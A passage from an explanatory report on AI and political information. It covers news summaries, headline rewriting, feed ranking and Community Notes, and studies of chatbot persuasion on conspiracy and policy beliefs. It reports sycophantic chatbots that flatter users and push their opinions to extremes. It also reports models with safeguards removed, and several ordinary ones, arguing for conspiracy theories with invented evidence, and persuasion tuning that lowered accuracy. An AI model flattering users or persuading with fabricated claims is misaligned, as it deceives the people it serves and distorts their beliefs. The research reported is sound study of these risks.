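As of April 2025, AllSides published no AI text without human review, and it had already written the warning it would attach if that changed. European law now requires less. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that an EU transparency rule has applied since August 2026 to AI-generated text that informs the public. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so a service like AllSides could publish its reviewed text without an AI label.

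Human review is a sensible safeguard, but editors who start from an AI draft can easily miss what it left out. Gable and Brechter give no error rate, readership figures or evidence of how the summaries affect readers. Verity's format is equally hard to judge from the outside. A useful experiment would show people a Verity page, an AllSides summary and an ordinary news article on the same story, then ask them what happened and what each side thinks.

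### Rewriting headlines to win trust

Changing only the wording can raise trust. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC that conservatives particularly distrusted. In the first experiment, with 176 Republicans, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. In a headline that called Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act a "license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". Conservatives trusted the new versions no more than the originals.

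In the second experiment, with 348 people from both parties, the model could rephrase whole headlines in a style meant to suit conservatives. The same headline now described Trump's action as "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives rated the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale, a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, judging by the spread of ratings in an earlier test. They were also slightly more inclined to think the headline told the whole story. Liberals trusted the rewritten headlines a little more too.

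Feroz and Kunst also used AI models to simulate the participants. All six models wrongly predicted that replacing single words would work, and three predicted that liberals would object to the rephrasing. A newsroom that tested its headlines only on simulated readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the first experiment.

Whether the rewritten headlines deserved the extra trust depends on what changed besides their tone. If the tone of an accurate headline puts conservatives off, a calmer version brings their trust closer to what the reporting deserves. But "viewed as permitting discrimination" presents the writer's own accusation as somebody else's, without saying whose. When other conservatives compared the original and rephrased headlines, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38.1 percent of cases, compared with 24.0 percent for the word replacements. The rise in trust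 remained after the researchers controlled for how similar in meaning people found the two versions, so changed meaning probably doesn't explain all of it.

The researchers didn't choose headlines for their accuracy, and they warn that the same method could make people more receptive to false ones. Researchers could test this by rewriting true and false headlines in the same way and comparing how much readers trust them. If trust rose equally for both, the technique would be raising trust without helping readers decide which headlines deserve it. It would then be safe to use only after somebody had checked the story, and it would be more honest if the article were made calmer along with the headline.

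### Tracing claims and keeping records

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that would give readers better reasons to trust a source than its name or tone. One is provenance tracing, which would let a reader tap on any claim and see where it came from. It would work in four steps:

1. Software splits a document into single claims and labels each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion.
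2. It follows the citations for each claim back to the original data or statement.
3. It scores the sources along the way, allowing for conflicts of interest and for sources that only cite each other.
4. A public database stores the results, so that other people can endorse or dispute each link.

For the answer about Sean McCann, tracing the sources would have led to a site that covered one subject and had no known publisher. It might also have shown that no source had compared the candidates' plans, and that the chatbot itself had concluded "most detailed" from whatever its search had found.

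Another proposal, reliability tracking, would score people and organizations on their past public statements. A system would sort the statements into factual claims, predictions and promises, then check whether the claims matched primary sources, whether the predictions came true and whether the person or organization kept the promises. Readers would see a separate score for each category and could look up the statements behind it. Forethought estimates the cost at between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person, which is affordable when the person being tracked is a politician whom thousands of people read about. The method is weakest for new publishers. The *Alaska Independent*, for example, registered its website in May 2026 and had almost no record to check before the election. Treating every newcomer as unreliable would be unfair to honest ones.

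The third proposal is to test AI systems for what Forethought calls epistemic virtue, meaning habits that help people form accurate beliefs. Some of these tests resemble the ones developers already use for even-handedness. Less familiar ones include a calibration test, which checks whether events a model rates as 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. Another would test a "pedantic mode", in which a model would have to avoid statements that are even ambiguously misleading. Testers would list every claim a careful reader could take from the model's answer and check each one, so a technically true sentence that gives a false impression would lower the model's score.

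### Who rates the raters

Any reliability score depends on somebody's decision about what is true. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or marking the claim as controversial. If users choose, someone who trusts only anti-vaccine websites would see those websites rated as reliable. Marking claims as controversial would let anyone weaken a well-supported claim by starting a dispute about it, creating false balance. It would be better to start by scoring things people can check without taking a side: whether a quotation is exact, whether the cited page supports the claim, whether a prediction came true and whether the publisher is named. These checks leave out a lot, but partisans would find it hard to object to them.

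Forethought also expects some people to game the scores by making only safe, boring claims or by deleting statements that have aged badly, and it suggests tracking deletions. It expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings, set up rival ones or sue. Publishing the method and the individual judgements would help against all three, because a critic would have to point to a particular mistake.

Errors can also accumulate over several steps, as Forethought acknowledges. If tracing a claim takes five steps and the software gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the final result is right only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), assuming that every step matters and the mistakes are independent. The mistakes may not be independent when one model performs all the steps, because a model that misreads a passage once may misread it again when checking its work. Using a different model or a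 person for the final check would help, provided they go back to the original source rather than the first model's summary of it.

The last difficulty is reliance on a few systems. NewsGuard already rates news sites, sells those ratings to chatbot users and audits the chatbots' choice of sources, and it supplied the fact checks for NPR's test. It may do all of this well, but if the main chatbots chose their sources by one company's ratings, a single mistaken rating could remove an honest newspaper from millions of answers, and auditors using the same ratings would count its absence as a success. Having several raters with different methods would make such mistakes easier to notice, because people could investigate the sites on which the raters disagreed. Someone would still need to check a random sample of the sites on which all the raters agreed.

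## Attention-driven distribution and high standards of evidence

A news service could check every claim, name its sources, correct its mistakes and still have hardly any readers. Much political material reaches people through social media feeds, where a careful summary of the abortion debate competes with jokes, insults and holiday photographs. A common argument concludes that careful sources will lose that competition:

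1. Feeds use engagement ranking, which puts first the posts likely to attract the most clicks, replies and viewing time.
2. Hostile or one-sided posts attract more engagement than other posts.
3. Careful posts that cover both sides attract less.
4. A source with high standards will therefore stay small unless distribution changes.

Researchers have tested the early steps much more thoroughly than the later ones.

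### How a feed scores a post

Twitter, now called X, was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. For each post, the software estimates how likely a particular user is to like it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

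In January 2026, X released a new version of its code built around technology from its Grok language model, the trade publication PPC Land reported. The new version predicts 15 user actions, including negative ones such as blocking the author.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. If a user has a 4 percent chance of liking a careful post about rent control and a 0.2 percent chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. If the same user has a 2 percent chance of liking an insulting post and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, that post scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. The insulting post ranks higher, although half as many people would like it and most of the replies might be complaints.

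Something similar seems to have happened on X. Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in the autumn of 2024 and asked them about their personal values. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions but had an outsized influence on what people saw next, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Democrats in particular replied to posts they disagreed with, and then got more of them. Stanford University (2026) explains that platforms use engagement to gauge interest partly because it is easy to measure.

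Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that X no longer favours replies in this way. Bier said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that giving much more weight to replies to friends had reduced it by an order of magnitude. If Bier's own figure is roughly correct, X removed most ragebait by changing one part of its ranking formula, while still ranking posts by engagement.

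### Whether hostility attracts attention

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose with those in a chronological feed of accounts the user followed. The 806 participants rated the first ten tweets from each feed, in mixed order. The algorithm's tweets were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

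Participants said they wanted to see the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, though they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all subjects. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm on, so time spent is a poor guide to what people want to read about politics.

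A later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds, produced a similar result. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 2,000 American partisans to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

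These studies establish that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts, but not that hostility is what attracts people. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that those expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes got no more engagement than moderate ones. This analysis was exploratory, and a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did find that toxic content increases engagement. Still, calm political posts might be able to compete with angry ones if the ranking formula gave less weight to arguments.

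### Whether careful work attracts less

There is much less evidence on careful, two-sided posts. The most relevant figures come from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler et al., 2026), which compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. Posts from news organizations appeared 58.1 percent less often in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27.4 percent more often. These figures are only indirect evidence about careful posts, because news organizations also publish plenty of careless work, and their posts often link to other websites, which gives a platform a separate reason to demote them.

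People may also value careful work without clicking on it. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. As noted earlier, readers approve of balanced chatbot answers almost as much as answers that favor their own side, but participants in the chatbot study had agreed to read whatever they received, so it did not test whether balanced answers would attract readers in a feed.

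Even if careful posts do badly in feeds, a careful source can grow in other ways. Wikipedia became one of the most visited sites in the world mainly through search engines and its reputation. Newspapers have also changed their standards as their business changed. *AI's Political Architecture* cites research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin finding that in 1870 almost 90 percent of the urban American dailies that covered politics openly declared a party allegiance. Cheaper printing and professional journalism later led papers to compete on neutral facts as well. So the argument's conclusion is too strong as a general rule, though it may well hold for a new source that depends on social media for readers.

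### What happens when researchers change the ranking

Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed several forms of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of a typical feed. After a week with far fewer of these posts, people rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did. People who saw more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder.

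The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent. However, users liked 4.15 percent of posts in the cleaned-up feeds, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group, and The Decoder reports that the cleaned-up feeds slightly reduced both likes and time spent. The platform probably loses a little engagement, but the study was too small to measure the loss well.

A larger, longer experiment tested several rankings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. Each of the 9,386 participants received either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. The table shows each alternative's effect on affective polarization, the dislike and distrust of people on the other political side.

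| Ranking | What it did | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which people defy their side's stereotype | Not distinguishable from chance |
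| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. This is a small change, equal to about two and a half years of the recent increase in American polarization. The estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way, which is mildly reassuring, but they relied on the same control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments would be.

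Engagement barely fell. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The extension didn't cover phone use, so some of that time may have moved from one device to another. For the same reason, a platform that applied these rankings on every device might see a bigger effect on polarization.

Add News, which put careful reporting in people's feeds, made people a little less hostile, but neither it nor any other ranking measurably improved their knowledge of the news. Add News also made people's experience of the platforms worse by 0.068 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant and that the added posts pushed out others that people valued.

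Ranking posts by what users say they want to see can also show them less from the other side. Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets in their study by how much each participant wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed had less anger, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. There were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so few were polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without adding more tweets from the participant's own side.

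Switching off a feed's algorithm may not undo its effect on people's political views. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, with no change in affective polarization. People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no comparable shift, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, often those of conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. A careful source could gain lasting readers in the same way if a platform promoted it for a while, although people in this study who switched feeds were no more likely to follow news outlets.

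### Whether chatbots escape the problem

Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control already wants an answer, so the chatbot doesn't have to compete with entertaining videos or provoke an argument to get their attention. It can therefore give a careful, two-sided answer to somebody who would have scrolled past the same text in a feed.

AI companies still need users to come back, and people like being agreed with, so sycophancy is a commercial problem as well as a technical one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. Like the engagement signals in a feed, such feedback is plentiful and easy to collect but only loosely related to whether the answer helped.

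A chatbot's agreement can also change people's political views. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that people held more extreme political opinions, and were more certain of them, after brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effects, but people preferred the sycophantic one, which they considered unbiased, and considered the challenging one highly biased. The effect on opinions came mainly from one-sided facts, and the enjoyment came mainly from validation. This suggests that a designer could keep some of the validation and still include facts that support the other side.

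These results complicate the finding in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all prefer unslanted answers. People may sincerely want an unbiased chatbot but mistake agreement with their views for a lack of bias. This mistake would favor models that echo a user's politics.

Advertising gives AI companies another incentive to hold users' attention. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not place them beside conversations about sensitive subjects such as politics. Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising. OpenAI's rules address the danger of advertisers paying to change answers, but an advertising business still earns more when people talk for longer. Forethought warns that companies might eventually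 try to influence users' opinions subtly, which is one reason it wants public tests of AI systems. Subscriptions also create pressure to please users, who can cancel if a chatbot keeps telling them they are wrong.

### How Community Notes finds agreement across sides

Ranking and training systems could reward content that people who usually disagree both approve of, rather than content that is simply popular. This approach is called bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that correct or add to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

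Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, when Twitter called the system Birdwatch. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with an intermediate option in between. The model predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater's intercept, iᵤ, is higher for people who tend to rate everything as helpful. The viewpoint factors, fᵤ and fₙ, place the rater and the note on a common scale, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software works out the raters' positions from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone labeling them as liberal or conservative.

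The note's intercept, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for the model's other terms. X's basic rule is to display notes with an intercept of at least about 0.40. The fitting process penalizes large intercepts more heavily than large viewpoint factors, so popularity that a shared viewpoint can explain adds little to a note's intercept.

Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1. Let μ be 0.3 and each rater's intercept be 0, and ignore the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

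| Note | "Helpful" among the 80 | "Helpful" among the 20 | Total | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.20 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.45 |

For note A, the average rating is 1 on the larger side and 0 on the smaller, so

0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

Adding the equations gives iₙ = 0.20 and fₙ = 0.50. For note B, both averages are 0.75, so iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0. X would display B but not A, even though more people found A helpful. In this example, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus μ, so the larger side gets no extra weight.

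The rule is less strict than maximum equal approval. A note that everyone on one side and half of the other side found helpful would also have an intercept of 0.45, even though the two sides approved of it at different rates. But like that standard, it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the 20 people in the example believed that vaccines cause autism, an accurate note saying otherwise might get the same ratings as note A.

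### What the notes achieve

Notes seem to slow the spread of the posts they appear on. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note reduced later growth in reposts by 55.1 percent for right-leaning posts and 41.8 percent for left-leaning posts. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites a study on the platform itself that found a reduction of up to 34 percent.

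The effect on misinformation as a whole is less certain. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one team first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 percent, but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results can be true if notes work well once they appear but usually appear too late, or on too few posts, to change total engagement. Analyses of X's public data have generally found that around nine in ten proposed notes never reach ordinary users. The rest often appear many hours after the post, and early notes prevent the most reposts.

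Besides slowing the spread of misleading posts, notes help readers identify them, and readers trust notes more than a bare warning label, whatever their politics. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes make authors more likely to delete misleading posts, but also provoke angrier replies and sometimes bring the corrected account more likes and followers.

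### Notes written by AI

AI could help produce notes faster. X now accepts notes written by bots, which need the same approval from human raters as any other note. Forethought estimates that a good model could research and draft a note for between 1 and 10 cents. At 10 cents, a note on a post with 10,000 readers would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader.

Some evidence suggests that AI can write notes people like. For *Supernotes* (2024), Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine several volunteers' notes into one and pick versions likely to win broad agreement. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time. But the notes people prefer aren't necessarily accurate, and a bot trained on ratings might learn to write vague notes because they offend fewer people. Researchers could check for this by having experts grade the accuracy of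 notes that raters approve, separately for human and AI writers.

Easier drafting also shifts the bottleneck to the volunteers, who have limited time to rate notes. Forethought suggests that software could predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful and display those immediately, then keep or remove them once real ratings come in. This would be much faster, but readers would see the results of a wrong prediction before anyone had checked it. A sensible compromise might be to use predictions only to decide which notes volunteers see first.

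### Four ways to reach more people

Changing the ranking would reach the most people, and the field experiments suggest that platforms could do it cheaply. The team behind the 2024 election experiment also tested a Bluesky feed that reduced the influence of extreme users and constant posters. Its users saw less toxic content, and after the election they enjoyed the platform more than users of the engagement feed did. Bridging can also distort perceptions. In simulated feeds with 7,295 participants, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that a bridging algorithm reduced moral and emotional political posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were.

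But platforms have little reason to accept even small losses. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports an experiment in which other ranking rules made people's beliefs more accurate. The researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary. Regulators would then have to say what a good feed contains, which raises the same objection as a government definition of neutrality. Requiring platforms to let users choose other companies' feeds would avoid that problem. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that some of its team members are building open-source software for such feeds on Bluesky.

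Most people don't choose an optional feed. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 76 percent of users were on X's default feed, although they could easily have switched to a chronological one. This is the best argument for default placement, which means building careful work into products people already use. Community Notes and AI summaries in search both reach people who would never visit a fact-checking site. A careful source that supplied such summaries could reach readers without their having to visit its site. But it would depend on a company that could drop it at any time, and its mistakes would reach everyone who used the product.

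Public or charitable funding lets a source survive without chasing attention. It doesn't bring readers, and funders can withdraw it, as Congress did in 2025 when it cancelled about $1.1 billion for American public broadcasters. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* notes that organizations with both plenty of money and good incentives are rare. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller organizations with good incentives publish evaluations of the tools that richer ones build. That looks like good value, since testing a chatbot costs far less than building one, and a published ranking gives every developer a reason to improve.

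Early reputation may matter more as AI improves. Forethought argues that AI systems will do more and more of the research and programming, so anyone with enough computing power will be able to build tools that help people work out what is true. Getting people to trust the right tools will then be harder than building them. People trust a tool more when many others use it, and that trust leads more people to adopt it, so a mediocre or dishonest tool that arrives early could be hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself.

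Forethought gives no data for this forecast, which fits some tools better than others. Community Notes already fits it, since notes are easy to draft but few are approved. Tools for questions of value or interpretation may remain hard to build, because developers can't easily tell whether an answer clarifies the question or merely feels satisfying. Forethought acknowledges this difficulty and worries that such tools could steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing.

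If the forecast is right, careful developers shouldn't wait until their tools are perfect, because someone less careful will take the early lead. They can start with forecasting, where a public record of predictions lets people check the tool's accuracy without trusting its maker. For tools that judge misinformation, Forethought recommends open methods and records that outsiders can inspect. Few readers will do so, but journalists and rival developers will, and they have an incentive to publicize mistakes.

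## Whether conversations with AI change beliefs

Many people can read a careful account of an issue without changing their opinions. Corrections and campaign advertisements usually shift beliefs only slightly, so many researchers were surprised that a short conversation with a chatbot could shift them considerably. The size of the shift depends on the kind of belief, the AI's instructions and, outside experiments, whether people have such conversations at all.

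### Conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often argued that people believe conspiracy theories to meet needs, such as a need for certainty or control, and many concluded that evidence would rarely change these beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had been too general to address each believer's own reasons.

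In the study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received the participant's reasons and an instruction to argue the participant out of the belief. They exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group chatted with the same model about something unrelated.

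Among people who talked with the AI, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about 20 percent of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27 percent of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Two months later, their average belief had not detectably recovered. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, though only by about 6 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

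In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the study, warned readers about problems in the study's data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published code applied different screening rules, and that a code-merging error added stray rows to the dataset. The researchers' archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has included corrected tables since September 2026, and its summary still gives a reduction of about 20 percent. The point figures above predate the correction and may change a little.

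Evidence beyond that dataset also supports the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced it in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a running review that found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such dialogues.

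The method also works on partisan beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply stating that the claims were wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to a person's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

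Conversations with AI reduce belief even in conspiracy theories that are only days old, when little published evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers conversations held just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The effect after the Trump shooting was 0.38 standard deviations, smaller than for older theories. Participants were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second attempt on Trump's life, though the evidence for this is much weaker.

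### Which part of the conversation does the work

A chatbot might change minds because it is polite, tireless, apparently neutral or well informed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which of these matters by changing one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The table shows how far belief fell, in points out of 100.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
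|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message answering the participant's reasons | 11.8 |
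| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The experiment could detect only large differences, of 6 or 7 points, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still have some effect. The instruction also removed facts, citations and logical argument together, so their separate effects are unknown. Every version responded to what the participant had written, so the experiment did not test how well a generic message would do.

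The second row is the most useful for designers. A model instructed only to inform, while still giving the relevant counterarguments, reduced false beliefs as much as one instructed to persuade. A system meant to correct conspiracy theories may therefore not need a persuasive goal.

The average change doesn't show how many people kept their belief. In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. Of those who began above the midpoint, 23 percent ended below it. That is remarkable for a conversation of a few minutes, but more than three-quarters of the believers still leaned towards the theory or were undecided.

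### The same method in reverse

If people respond to evidence, a chatbot should be less persuasive when it argues for a falsehood, because good evidence for it is scarcer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of these theories false.

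In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained to ignore its safeguards. It lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, still raised belief by 11.9 points, nearly as much. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard the case against one did.

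The one sign that the truth had an advantage was that 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one. This may be because weak evidence is enough to make people think a theory might be true, but good evidence is better at settling the question completely.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its case against conspiracies stayed about as effective, at 11.0 points, but its case for them fell to 4.6. The drop occurred partly because the model sometimes started gathering accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

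The last experiment compared four models that were among the strongest at the time, all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points. Newer models have replaced all four, but the results show that a very capable model can refuse this work, though capability alone doesn't ensure that it will.

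Two other results suggest that the damage can be limited. When the researchers followed a misleading conversation with one that corrected its false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. People were also much more willing to change what they would post in public after hearing the case against a theory than after hearing the case for it. However, both results come from favourable conditions, since the correction arrived within minutes and the posts were only mock-ups.

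### Opinions about policy

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, drawn from both left and right. The model's task was to persuade people of a stance that the researchers had chosen in advance. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical conversation left people 9.4 points closer to the chosen stance, on a 100-point scale, than a control group. Among people who had initially disagreed with the stance, the difference was 15.2 points. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later, so opinions about policy seem to revert more than beliefs about conspiracies do.

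Because the study varied so many features at once, it can rank them:

- Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 percent. The most successful method trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that one. With this help, a small open model from Meta went from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger OpenAI model.
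- Instructions raised the effect by as much as 27 percent. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence gave 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Instructions to reframe an issue in moral terms did worse than the simple one.
- A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.
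- Personalization added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1, even when the model knew the person's initial opinion, age, gender and party.

The 51 percent is a best case, since choosing among draft replies added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The finding about small models is more troubling because anyone can download and retrain these models.

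Personalization has only a weak effect on persuasion, contrary to the common fear that AI will learn each voter's secrets and exploit them. Tailored conversations still work on conspiracy theories, probably because the model responds to the reasons a person has given. Knowing that someone is a 40-year-old woman who votes Labour is much less helpful for changing her mind about rail fares.

The evidence is less clear on how much the conversation itself adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. An earlier study by Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), compared four approaches, some customized to the reader and some interactive. All four shifted attitudes, but neither customizing nor interaction did much better than a single generic message.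 These experiments were far smaller than Hackenburg's, and an advantage of 3 points is easy to miss in a small experiment. A nine-minute conversation also has room for many more facts than a 200-word message, so its advantage may come mainly from the extra material.

### What persuasion costs in accuracy

Facts, or statements that look like facts, explain much of the variation in these results. Across the versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in effect between versions, and 75 percent among models that companies had post-trained themselves. This is a correlation, however, and the shortened conversations about conspiracy theories worked at least as well as the standard ones with a third fewer claims. Someone who has explained why they believe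 a theory may need only the facts that address those reasons, while the number of claims may matter more for someone with a loosely held opinion.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a model with web search whose ratings closely matched those of human fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This version was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 percentage points lower.

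These percentages understate how much false information a person would read, because the most persuasive conversations also contained the most claims. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0 percent were inaccurate. In the most persuasive versions there were 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate:

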